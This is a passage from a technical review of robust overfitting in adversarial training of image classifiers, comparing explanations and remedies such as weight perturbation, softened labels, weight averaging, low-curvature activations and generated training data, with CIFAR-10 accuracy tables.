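This raised robust accuracy under A³ from 51.80% without smoothing to 54.03%. Spreading the same total amount of smoothing evenly over all images gave 51.99%. Because the comparison changes only where the smoothing goes, it shows more clearly than temporal ensembling that softening matters mostly for hard images.

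Giving hard images more weight has the opposite effect, though testing with PGD can hide this. Dong, Liu and Shang tested GAIRAT, whose training objective emphasises low-quality images. It scored 59.51% under ten-step PGD, compared with 52.07% for plain PGD training, but 32.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.12% for plain training.

### Natural images or perturbations

An attacked image consists of a natural image and a perturbation, and the experiments above removed or kept both together. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, tried to separate their effects. They trained three networks identically up to epoch 100. After that, the first continued as before, the second stopped training on images with a loss below 1.7, and the third trained on those images without perturbations.

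The first and third networks overfitted severely, while the second overfitted much less. The second and third differ only in whether the natural images are present, so Yu, Shi and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting originates in the natural data.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Training on unperturbed images rewards a network for using patterns that an attack can easily alter. These images made up a large share of the third network's training set after epoch 100, and this alone could have lowered its robust accuracy. Its decline may resemble robust overfitting but have a different cause.

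Their own remedy provides evidence that the natural images are not the only cause of robust overfitting. Starting at epoch 100, they attacked the low-loss images with budgets from 0 to 24/255 and kept the normal 8/255 for the rest. Larger budgets on the low-loss images led to milder overfitting, and from about 16/255 the learning curve showed almost none. The natural images were the same in every run and only the perturbations changed, so the perturbations must be part of the cause.

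Yu, Shi and colleagues give perturbations a role in their full explanation. They propose a vicious circle. A network is more robust on some training images than on test images, so the attacks generated in training differ from those generated in testing. Training on these attacks makes the network's features generalise less well, which widens the difference in robustness.

Another of their experiments supports the first part of the circle. Between epochs 50 and 100, before any learning-rate cut, they shifted each training image slightly in the direction opposite to an attack and then attacked it as usual, leaving the test images unchanged. Robust test accuracy fell, and when they increased the shift gradually over the 50 epochs, the curve resembled ordinary robust overfitting. Such a decline can therefore occur at the full learning rate if the training images become easier to defend than the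 test images. It is less certain that the same process drives the decline in normal training, because normal training does not shift the images this way.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues instead left the training images unchanged and examined which features the network uses to classify them. They distinguished features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Shared features help a network rule out the remaining classes, since an image with wheels is unlikely to be a frog. But they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle, which a one-hot label penalises. Wei and colleagues proposed that the network learns both kinds of features at first and later stops using the shared ones because this lowers the training loss further.

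To measure this, they took the features in the network's last layer before the output and calculated how much each contributes to the score of the correct class. Averaging over the attacked test images of class i gives a vector A_i. The similarity of two classes is the cosine between their vectors, and the sum of all positive similarities is the class attribution similarity, or CAS:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},\,0)$$

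Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so CAS cannot exceed 90. In the network trained at 8/255, CAS fell from 25.6 (about 0.28 per pair) at the best checkpoint to 9.0 (0.10 per pair) at the last. Maps of the image regions behind each decision suggest the same change. On one attacked photograph of a car, the best checkpoint relied on the whole vehicle, including a wheel, while the last checkpoint relied on the roof and misclassified the image.

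| Training budget | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The falls in CAS and robust accuracy both shrink as the budget grows beyond 8/255. Wei and colleagues explain that a stronger attack prevents the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose. Networks trained by knowledge distillation, where a second network supplies soft labels, had a similar CAS at the best and last checkpoints and overfitted less.

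However, CAS is an imperfect guide to robustness. In the 8/255 run, CAS was 16.7 at epoch 10 and only 9.0 at the end of training, yet robust accuracy was higher at the end (42.5%) than at epoch 10 (36.9%). Shared features are lost as robust accuracy declines after its peak, but this loss cannot be the only thing that determines robust accuracy.

The evidence is also correlational. A direct test would force a network to keep its shared features and change nothing else, whereas distillation also changes the labels. Wei and colleagues instead analysed a linear classifier with three classes and proved that, above a certain budget, training sets the weight on shared features to zero, although a positive weight would make the classifier more likely to predict the correct class under attack. Soft labels raise the budget at which this happens. Their analysis averages over the whole data distribution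 rather than a finite training set, so it can explain why training discards useful features but not why training and test accuracy move in opposite directions.

### Trainer and attacker

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) re-examine the role of the learning rate. They treat the min-max problem as a game between the trainer and the attacker, in which robust accuracy stays level while neither has an advantage. A lower learning rate lets the trainer fit finer details around each training image, and the attacker, whose budget is unchanged, can no longer match it.

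The first experiment varied only the timing of the learning-rate cut. Robust overfitting never appeared in the run without a cut, but it began immediately after the cut in every other run, so long training alone is not enough to cause it. In further runs, the size of the cut at epoch 100 ranged from no change to division by 20, and larger cuts produced steadily more overfitting. The SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues overfitted before any cut, but they are compatible with this result because they started at a low learning rate.

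Wang and colleagues then looked at what the network learns after the cut. They collected the attacked training images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 and tested it on them again after epoch 150. Without a cut, the network still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. With a cut, it classified most of them correctly, but the improvement did not extend to test images.

Their explanation of the harm relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can alter. Suppose an attack adds dog-like patterns to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the learning-rate cut, the network memorises the correct label and so associates those dog-like patterns with "cat". An attacker can then more easily get a test image of a dog classified as a cat, because some patterns typical of dogs already lead to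 that label.

Only this account predicts that if attacked training images of cats often passed for dogs before the cut, attacked test images of dogs will increasingly pass for cats after it. Wang and colleagues found this correlation between errors in opposite directions. It rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero in a run without one. The table of test errors by class also became more symmetric. Successful attacks on test images contained fewer and fewer features of the class that the network wrongly chose, as expected if such features are no longer necessary to fool it.

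Wang and colleagues trained networks at budgets from 0 to 20/255 and found that overfitting increased up to about 10/255, then decreased. Overconfident labels alone do not easily explain the decrease, because labels should become less appropriate as the budget grows. The decrease makes sense if overfitting also requires the network to memorise the training examples, since attacks beyond a certain budget are too strong for it to fit.

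Weakening the trainer or strengthening the attacker can restore the balance. ReBAT, the remedy of Wang and colleagues, weakens the trainer by cutting the learning rate less and penalising differences between the network's predictions and those made with a running average of its weights. With ReBAT, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the end of training. Using a stronger attack after the learning-rate cut also reduced overfitting, as in the trials of Yu, Shi and colleagues, but a perturbation budget of 16/255 on all images harmed robustness.

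### Are the two kinds of removal really opposed?

Removing low-loss images and removing hard ones partly select the same images, even though difficulty is measured over the whole of training and loss at a single moment. For example, an image that the network gets wrong under attack until epoch 120 and right from then on is correct 40% of the time over 200 epochs, so Dong, Liu and Shang would rank it as harder than an image that the network learned early. After epoch 120 its loss is probably below 1.5, so Yu, Han and colleagues would remove it too. They found that the most harmful images were those that, like this one, crossed the threshold after the learning-rate cut.

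Removing every low-loss image removes hard images as well as easy ones. With the threshold at a probability of about 22%, an image drops out of training soon after the network starts to fit it, so hard images drop out before the network can memorise them. The success of this method is therefore not evidence that easy images cause the overfitting.

In the other half of the experiment, Yu, Han and colleagues removed high-loss images at about epoch 100, and the overfitting remained. This result is harder to reconcile, because the removed images should include many of the hardest. Dong, Xu and colleagues got a contrary result with Co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other and leave out those with a high loss. Co-teaching reduced the drop under ten-step PGD from 7.72 points to 0.75.

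The number of images removed may explain some of the disagreement, since Dong, Liu and Shang had to remove about 30% of them to eliminate overfitting in PGD training. The loss at a single epoch is also a noisier measure of difficulty than a record of the whole run. A better experiment would sort the images by both measures and remove equal numbers from each of the four combinations at the same epoch. If the hard-image explanation is right, removing images that are hard over the whole run should reduce overfitting regardless of their loss at that epoch, while removing images that were easy throughout should not.

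### Whether one explanation can absorb the others

Remedies derived from competing explanations all reduce the drop in robust accuracy, so their success does not show which explanation is correct. The table compares these remedies on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer networks, using AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each group's baseline is plain PGD training.

| Source | Method | Best | Last | Drop |
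|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Baseline | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| | Uniform label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| | Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |
| Yu, Han and colleagues | Baseline | 47.99% | 42.08% | 5.91 |
| | MLCAT, weight perturbation | 50.70% | 50.32% | 0.38 |
| Yu, Shi and colleagues | Baseline | 48.09% | 42.01% | 6.08 |
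| | Extra augmentation of low-loss images | 48.48% | 44.44% | 4.04 |
| | Stronger attack on low-loss images | 49.37% | 45.97% | 3.40 |
| Wang and colleagues | Baseline | 47.51% | 42.31% | 5.20 |
| | ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | −0.09 |

Wang and colleagues offer the broadest framework. They interpret soft labels as a correction of false associations, weight perturbation as a limit on the trainer, and data augmentation as a way to disrupt non-robust features. The reversed shifts of Yu, Shi and colleagues also fit this framework, because they weaken the attacker. But almost anything that slows the fitting of training images counts as "rebalancing", so the success of another remedy adds little support for the framework. The mirrored errors between pairs of classes are better evidence, because they could easily have been absent.

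The hard-image account fits within this framework and makes it more precise. Wang and colleagues describe when the network becomes able to memorise, and Lee and colleagues identify which images it memorises. The label account then describes part of the same process, in which one-hot labels push the network to memorise. This would explain why softening labels works best when it is concentrated on hard images, and why a small learning rate is harmful even though the labels don't change when the learning rate is cut.

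In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and Yu (2023) propose a link between memorisation and the low-loss images. They found that when a network memorises an attacked image too strongly, it tends to be highly confident about the unaltered version. Removing or augmenting these high-confidence natural images reduced both robust and catastrophic overfitting. High confidence may be a sign that memorisation has already happened. If so, it identifies which images to remove or augment but doesn't show that they were easy from the start.

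The loss of shared features could likewise be a consequence of memorisation. A network that recognises individual training images can classify them with less reliance on features such as wheels or fur, so CAS would fall even if memorisation alone caused robust overfitting. Alternatively, training on one-hot labels could weaken the network's use of shared features, leaving memorisation as the only way to fit some images. Measuring CAS in networks trained without the hardest images would help to distinguish these explanations. If CAS still fell after the learning-rate cut while robust accuracy held steady, the loss of shared features could not be the main cause of robust overfitting.

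## Trials of remedies: early stopping, smoothing and more data

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch where it did best under attack. It requires no theory of the cause and almost no extra computation, so other remedies should be judged against it. To improve on early stopping, a method has to raise peak robust accuracy, not just prevent the late fall. Papers on remedies often report the two effects together, and the prevented fall is usually much larger than the rise in the peak.

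### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping needs a validation set of images kept out of both training and the final test. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images for this purpose. After each epoch, the trainer attacks these images, records the network's accuracy and saves the weights if the accuracy is the highest so far. After the run, the trainer tests only the saved network on the test set. In their experiment, the validation curve followed the test curve closely, so choosing the weights this way lost almost no robustness.

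Choosing the checkpoint on the test set inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints near the peak all have a true robust accuracy of 53%, and their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest of the ten will be about 53.6% on average. This inflation matters because the reported gains from many remedies are only one or two points. It grows if researchers also use the test set to choose other settings, such as the strength of a penalty.

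Some published tables report the highest accuracy each method reached against each attack at any point in training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced one of the most widely used remedies, does this in its main comparison. The figures in one row may therefore come from different checkpoints, and it may be that no single network achieved them all.

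Early stopping sacrifices some natural accuracy, which often continues to rise after robust accuracy has peaked. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard network had a natural accuracy of 81.62% at its most robust checkpoint and 83.73% at the end of training. Preventing the late fall in robust accuracy can therefore be useful even if the peak doesn't improve, since the trainer can keep those two points of natural accuracy.

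### Penalties, cutout and mixup

Rice and colleagues tested whether the usual remedies for overfitting could do better than early stopping. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four of them:

- An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero.
- An ℓ2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large ones.
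- Cutout masks a random square of each training image.
- Mixup trains on weighted blends of two images and of their labels.

The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for the best setting of each method. The last figure is an average over the final five epochs. Without any of these additions, the best checkpoint reached 53.3% and the checkpoint chosen on the validation set reached 53.1%.

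| Method | Best | Last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 |

Rice and colleagues tuned each of the four methods, but none matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Combining them with early stopping added at most 0.4 points, a gain that lucky selection could explain. Cutout and mixup shrank the drop considerably. But for every method, weak settings left the overfitting in place, and settings strong enough to remove it also kept the network from fitting the training images well.

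### Adversarial weight perturbation

Later methods achieved more by smoothing the network's weights or its training targets. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is motivated by a link between the train-test robust gap and how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. Researchers measure this sensitivity by moving the weights in a random direction, attacking the training images afresh and recording how much the loss rises. If it rises slowly, the loss landscape around those weights is called flat. In the original experiments on PreActResNet-18, the landscape was flat up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap widened, eventually to about 41 points.

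Flatness alone is not enough. Among the methods compared, early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because its robust training accuracy was only about 60%. AWP aims to keep the landscape flat while the network goes on learning. It adds a second attacker, which perturbs the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

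Here v is the change to the weights, and v_l and θ_l are the parts of v and θ that belong to layer l. The constant γ limits each layer's change relative to the size of its weights. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have norm 20 can change by at most 0.1. A relative limit makes sense because layers differ in scale, and because multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten can leave the network's outputs unchanged.

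For each batch of images, the method works as follows:

1. PGD attacks the images in ten steps, as usual.
2. One gradient step shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch.
3. The trainer computes the ordinary training gradient at the shifted weights.
4. The trainer removes the shift and applies that gradient to the original weights.

The extra work is about one gradient computation on top of the eleven that adversarial training already needs, and training took about 8% longer.

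AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training, measured under PGD with 20 steps, from 44.44% to 54.73%, a gain of 10.3 points. Most of this gain comes from preventing the late fall in accuracy. Plain PGD training had peaked at 52.79%, so early stopping alone would have recovered 8.4 points, and training with AWP to the end added 1.9 more. AWP peaked at 55.39%, 2.6 points above the plain peak.

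*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes the benefit of AWP mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations somewhat improved the best checkpoint's robustness, but large ones reduced it. A plausible explanation is that resisting large weight changes uses some of the network's limited capacity, leaving less for resisting input changes. In the original experiments, γ = 0.02 also lowered both training and test robustness, even though it produced the flattest landscape.

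The direction of the shift matters. Random changes to the weights had to be about 200 times larger to produce a similarly flat landscape, and changes that large made the network hard to train.

The gains also hold under AutoAttack and on larger networks. With the 34-layer Wide ResNet WRN-34-10, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% for plain PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which uses AWP as one of the baselines for a newer method, lists AWP's CIFAR-10 accuracy as 81.11% on unaltered images and 50.09% under AutoAttack.

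### Weight averaging with softened targets

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are an average of the trained network's weights over time. The copy usually has no influence on training and serves only as the finished network. Averaging smooths out the movement of the weights from step to step and gives some of the benefit of combining many networks' predictions while running only one. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) counts every saved set of weights equally, whereas an exponential moving average favours recent ones.

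Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined SWA with softened targets. They suspected that the network overfits partly to the attacked images generated early in training. As AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* explains, their loss has three parts: the usual loss on attacked images with one-hot labels, a penalty for departing from the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher network, and the same penalty for a teacher with standard training. Training the two teachers first roughly doubles the computation. Robust accuracy rose by 0.22 to 2.03 points, depending on the dataset.

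Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared this method with several others on a ResNet-18 in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*. Its best accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.22%, against 46.96% for plain PGD training, and it reduced the gap between training and test robust accuracy at the end of training from 42.05 to 20.77 points. They do not report robust test accuracy at the last checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of the late fall in that accuracy remained.

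Their own method needs no separately trained teacher. From the first learning-rate cut, the teacher is a moving average of the network being trained, and the loss penalises differences between the network's predictions on attacked images and the teacher's predictions on unaltered ones. This method reached 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a gap of 17.41 points. When they removed the averaging and used the network itself as the teacher, the gap hardly changed, and robust accuracy rose more slowly but ended close to the same level. In this method, the penalty therefore accounted for most of the reduction in overfitting, and averaging helped mainly soon after the cut.

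Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, used the averaged network to rewrite the labels themselves. For each image, the new target is a mixture of the averaged network's prediction and the one-hot label:

$$\text{target} = \lambda_i\, p_{\text{avg}}(x_i) + (1-\lambda_i)\, y_i$$

Suppose the averaged network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.3 for dog. With λ = 0.8, the target becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60 for cat and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for dog. If the averaged network is wrong, with 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for cat, the method reduces λ by the difference of 0.2, to 0.6. The target is then 0.58 for cat and 0.30 for dog, so the true class still has the higher probability. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training because the averaged network becomes more reliable.

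Wu and colleagues tested the components separately and together, always using the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. These figures therefore measure peak robust accuracy and are unaffected by the decline later in training.

| Method (CIFAR-10, AutoAttack) | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.81% | 52.12% |
| Weight averaging | 49.93% | 53.97% |
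| Softened targets | 50.38% | 53.25% |
| Weight averaging and softened targets | 50.85% | 54.10% |
| Weight averaging and AWP | 50.72% | 55.01% |
| All three | 51.18% | 55.26% |

The gains overlap, and each technique seems to provide much of the same benefit as the others. On the ResNet-18, averaging alone added 1.12 points and softened targets alone added 1.57, but the two together added only 2.04. On the larger network, softened targets added only 0.25 points once averaging and AWP were in place, though Wu and colleagues kept the ResNet-18 settings, so some tuning might help.

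Weight averaging remains competitive. In November 2026, Pan compared methods on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. A new single-step method with a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, ahead of every earlier fast method. Only multi-step PGD training with weight averaging scored higher, and it takes several times as much computation.

### Activation functions with low curvature

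Changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, can also make a network smoother. The usual choice, ReLU, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a sharp bend at zero. SiLU, defined as x · sigmoid(x), has a gentle curve there instead. Singla and colleagues define the curvature of a smooth activation as the largest value of its second derivative.

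In a two-layer network, the curvature of the activation function directly affects how quickly the output's slope changes with the input. If the slope changes slowly, it steepens less as an attacker follows it, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation to cross the decision boundary. Singla and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not prove that lower curvature always gives more robustness.

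They trained a ResNet-18 with several activations and attacked it using 20-step PGD with five restarts. With ReLU, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 51.06% to 49.25% at the end of training. With SiLU, the fall was smaller, from 49.41% to 48.91%, but the peak was 1.65 points lower, and the ReLU network was still slightly more robust after overfitting. SiLU was more useful on CIFAR-100, where its peak was almost the same as ReLU's (25.82% against 25.91%) and its final robust accuracy was much higher (24.29% against 18.81%).

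In parametric Swish, x · sigmoid(βx), β controls the curvature, and a larger β gives a sharper bend. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 widened the train-test robust gap at the end of training from 1.76 to 38.57 points, but it also raised robust test accuracy from 45.24% to 50.63%. The gap alone is therefore not enough to judge a remedy. With early stopping, β = 10 also beat ReLU by 0.33 points.

Like other regularisers, low curvature appears to limit how closely the network can fit adversarially perturbed training images. It helps most when robust test accuracy would otherwise fall sharply late in training and the trainer wants to finish the full run.

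### Parameter interpolation

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, slow the movement of the weights from one epoch to the next. Each epoch begins from the stored weights θ′ and trains normally to reach new weights θ. The trainer then mixes the two:

$$\theta'_n = \lambda_n\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda_n)\,\theta_n, \qquad \lambda_n = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

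The next epoch starts from the mixture, which is the main difference from ordinary weight averaging, where training continues from the unaveraged weights. The new weights make up 82% of the mixture after the first epoch (λ = 2/11), 45% after the tenth and 7% after the 120th and last. The network can therefore change freely early on, when its weights hold little useful information, but changes little in late epochs. Liu and colleagues prove that the mixed network's predictions approach those of the previous epoch as λ approaches 1. This explains why the curve becomes steadier, but it does not show that the final weights generalise well.

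On a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.33% to 41.36% with plain PGD training, but only from 48.80% to 47.97% with the full method. The full method also includes a new loss term, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for an unaltered image and its attacked version after scaling both sets of outputs to the same length. The ResNet-18 figures therefore don't separate the contributions of the method's parts.

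Results for a Wide ResNet of depth 32 separate the effect of interpolation from that of the new loss. Without the new loss, interpolation raised the accuracy of plain PGD training by 4.03 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.57 points under AutoAttack. With TRADES, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.35 points, from 50.38% to 53.73%. How much interpolation helps therefore depends on the training loss, and the PGD figure alone would have greatly exaggerated its benefit for plain training.

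### Comparing the late fall and the peak

The table lists the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with each remedy under the baseline from the same source. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Source | Network and attack | Method | Best | Last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | PreActResNet-18, PGD-20 | Plain PGD training | 52.79% | 44.44% | 8.35 |
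| | | AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 0.66 |
| Singla and colleagues | ResNet-18, PGD-20 with 5 restarts | ReLU | 51.06% | 49.25% | 1.81 |
| | | SiLU | 49.41% | 48.91% | 0.50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Plain PGD training | 46.96% | – | – |
| | | Two teachers and SWA | 49.22% | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Plain PGD training | 48.81% | 43.19% | 5.62 |
| | | Softened targets | 50.38% | 47.18% | 3.20 |
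| | | TRADES | 50.10% | 48.17% | 1.93 |
| | | TRADES with softened targets | 51.02% | 50.40% | 0.62 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Plain PGD training | 46.33% | 41.36% | 4.97 |
| | | Interpolation and new loss | 48.80% | 47.97% | 0.83 |

Comparisons are safe only within one source. Under AutoAttack, the peak accuracy of plain PGD training on a ResNet-18 ranges from 46.33% to 48.81% across sources, and this 2.5-point spread is as large as most of the gains. Among other differences in setup, Liu and colleagues trained for 120 epochs from a learning rate of 0.01, while the others trained for 200 epochs from 0.1, and Singla and colleagues used only 90% of the training images. The drop of 0.66 points for AWP is approximate, because the best and last values come from separate parts of the paper that give different values of γ.

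Remedies can be judged by comparing a network trained to the end with the remedy against a plain network stopped at its peak robustness. AWP finishes 1.9 points above the plain network's peak, and interpolation with the new loss finishes 1.6 points above it. Softened targets alone raise the peak, but the network still overfits afterwards and finishes 1.6 points below the plain network's peak. SiLU nearly removes the fall but lowers the peak, so it finishes 2.2 points below. TRADES with softened targets finishes 0.3 points above the peak of ordinary TRADES. The distinction between raising the peak and reducing the later fall matters for remedies based on a particular explanation of robust overfitting, such as ReBAT and MLCAT. The best of these also raised the peak by about three points.

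On an 18-layer network, several remedies can almost eliminate the late drop in robust accuracy, but with only CIFAR-10's training images, accuracy under AutoAttack stays at around 51%. More data, usually combined with larger networks, has brought much larger improvements.

### Unlabelled images

Extra images do not need to come with labels. In the usual method, the trainer first fits an ordinary classifier to the labelled images and uses it to label the others. The adversarial training loss is a weighted sum of the losses on the original and newly labelled images. Some of the new labels are wrong, but the network trains on many more examples of each class.

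Rice and colleagues added 500,000 training images from TinyImages, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. This was the only addition that clearly beat early stopping. The best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% without the extra images. Average accuracy at the end of training was 52.9%, which is 6.9 points lower than the best checkpoint, but Rice and colleagues attribute most of the difference to instability. Robust test accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs, ten times the usual figure, and the curve showed no severe decline. Early stopping was still worthwhile because it avoided ending on a bad epoch.

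The AWP experiments also suggest that more data already provides much of the benefit of smoothing, although this is weak evidence because it is one comparison across two networks. A Wide ResNet trained with the TRADES loss and unlabelled data reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a slightly deeper network trained with TRADES but without the extra data reached 53.08%. AWP added 0.52 points to the first result and 3.09 to the second.

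These results come from nearly ideal conditions, because the unlabelled images have the same origin as the test set. Such a collection may not exist for other classification problems.

### Augmentation with weight averaging

Data augmentation makes new training images by altering existing ones. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that it can raise robust accuracy considerably when the trainer also averages the weights. The techniques that worked best combined images spatially, for example by pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another, rather than blending whole images as mixup does. Earlier, disappointing trials of cutout and mixup had suggested that augmentation was of little use in adversarial training.

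Weight averaging and data augmentation plausibly work better together. If the network's robustness peaks and then declines, a long average includes more and more weights from the decline. Augmentation delays or prevents the decline, so the average can include many good sets of weights. With a large network and no outside data, this combination reached 60.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as a smaller network had achieved with half a million extra images.

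### Generated images and scaling laws

Generated images remove the need for an outside collection. A diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, learns from the CIFAR-10 training set and then generates as many new images as the trainer wants. Wu and colleagues tested this approach on CIFAR-100 with one million generated images. On a WRN-34-10 already trained with softened targets, weight averaging and AWP, adding the images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.60% to 32.19%. On 18-layer networks, the same three smoothing techniques reached 28.50% without generated images, matching an earlier method that used a million of them.

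Better generators and far more images raised robust accuracy further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model to generate 50 million images for CIFAR-10. Its largest network, a 70-layer Wide ResNet, reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.58 points above the previous record, and 93.25% on unaltered images. Natural accuracy was about ten points higher than in typical adversarially trained 18-layer networks, so the gain in robustness did not come at its expense.

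In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far this approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, then fitted formulas that predict robustness from these three variables. The formulas showed that earlier record holders had divided their computation poorly between network size and data. By dividing it better, they beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for each prediction. Their best network, with 94 layers, reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

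The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. To see why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some perturbations within 8/255 had changed these small images so much that the original label no longer fitted. The perturbation budget therefore partly explains the remaining ten-point gap, and 100% is not a sensible target at 8/255.

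*MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, modified that 94-layer network after training and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack further, to 75.28%. The method suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals around their average values. These variations carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 in late 2026 is therefore at least 75.28%, about 24 points above what the smoothing methods achieve on an 18-layer network without extra data.

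Each of these record figures describes one saved network, so they don't show whether robust accuracy fell late in the run. In smaller experiments, Wang, Pang and colleagues found that the best-to-last drop shrank as they added generated images. The memorisation account predicts this, because a network trained on each generated image only a few times has little opportunity to memorise it. The evidence for the largest networks is indirect, but it suggests that enough varied data makes the late fall a minor problem. These networks still misclassify more than a fifth of test images under attack.

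## Tests at perturbations larger than the training budget

Almost all the robust accuracies given so far come from attacks at the training budget, usually 8/255, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that budget. Tests at larger budgets show how quickly robustness declines and could also show what kind of damage robust overfitting does.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots a classifier's error against the test budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, define it for a classifier f and a distance d as

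$$R_d^f(\varepsilon) = P\big(\{(x,y) : \exists\, x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\}\big)$$

The robust error at ε is the share of images for which some input within distance ε gets the wrong label. At ε = 0 it equals the ordinary error on unaltered images. If the error rises from 50% at 8/255 to 60% at 10/255, then for 10% of the images the smallest perturbation that causes an error lies between those two sizes. A curve measured with an attack may understate the true error, as any attack result may.

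Many papers report only one point on this curve. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one budget. To show why this matters, they attacked published CIFAR-10 networks that all had the same small design of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives robust error, so lower is better.

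| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin regularisation for two norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

The second method minimises an upper bound on the loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Margin regularisation pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images. Plain adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one point, but it goes from 5 points better than the provable method to 19 points worse, a change far too large to be noise.

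These networks are weak by current standards, so their ranking no longer matters much, but the fact that their curves cross still does. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there exist data and two classifiers such that one classifier scores higher at every budget in the first set and the other scores higher at every budget in the second. A better score at 8/255 therefore does not guarantee a better score at 12/255.

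### The shape of the curve near the training budget

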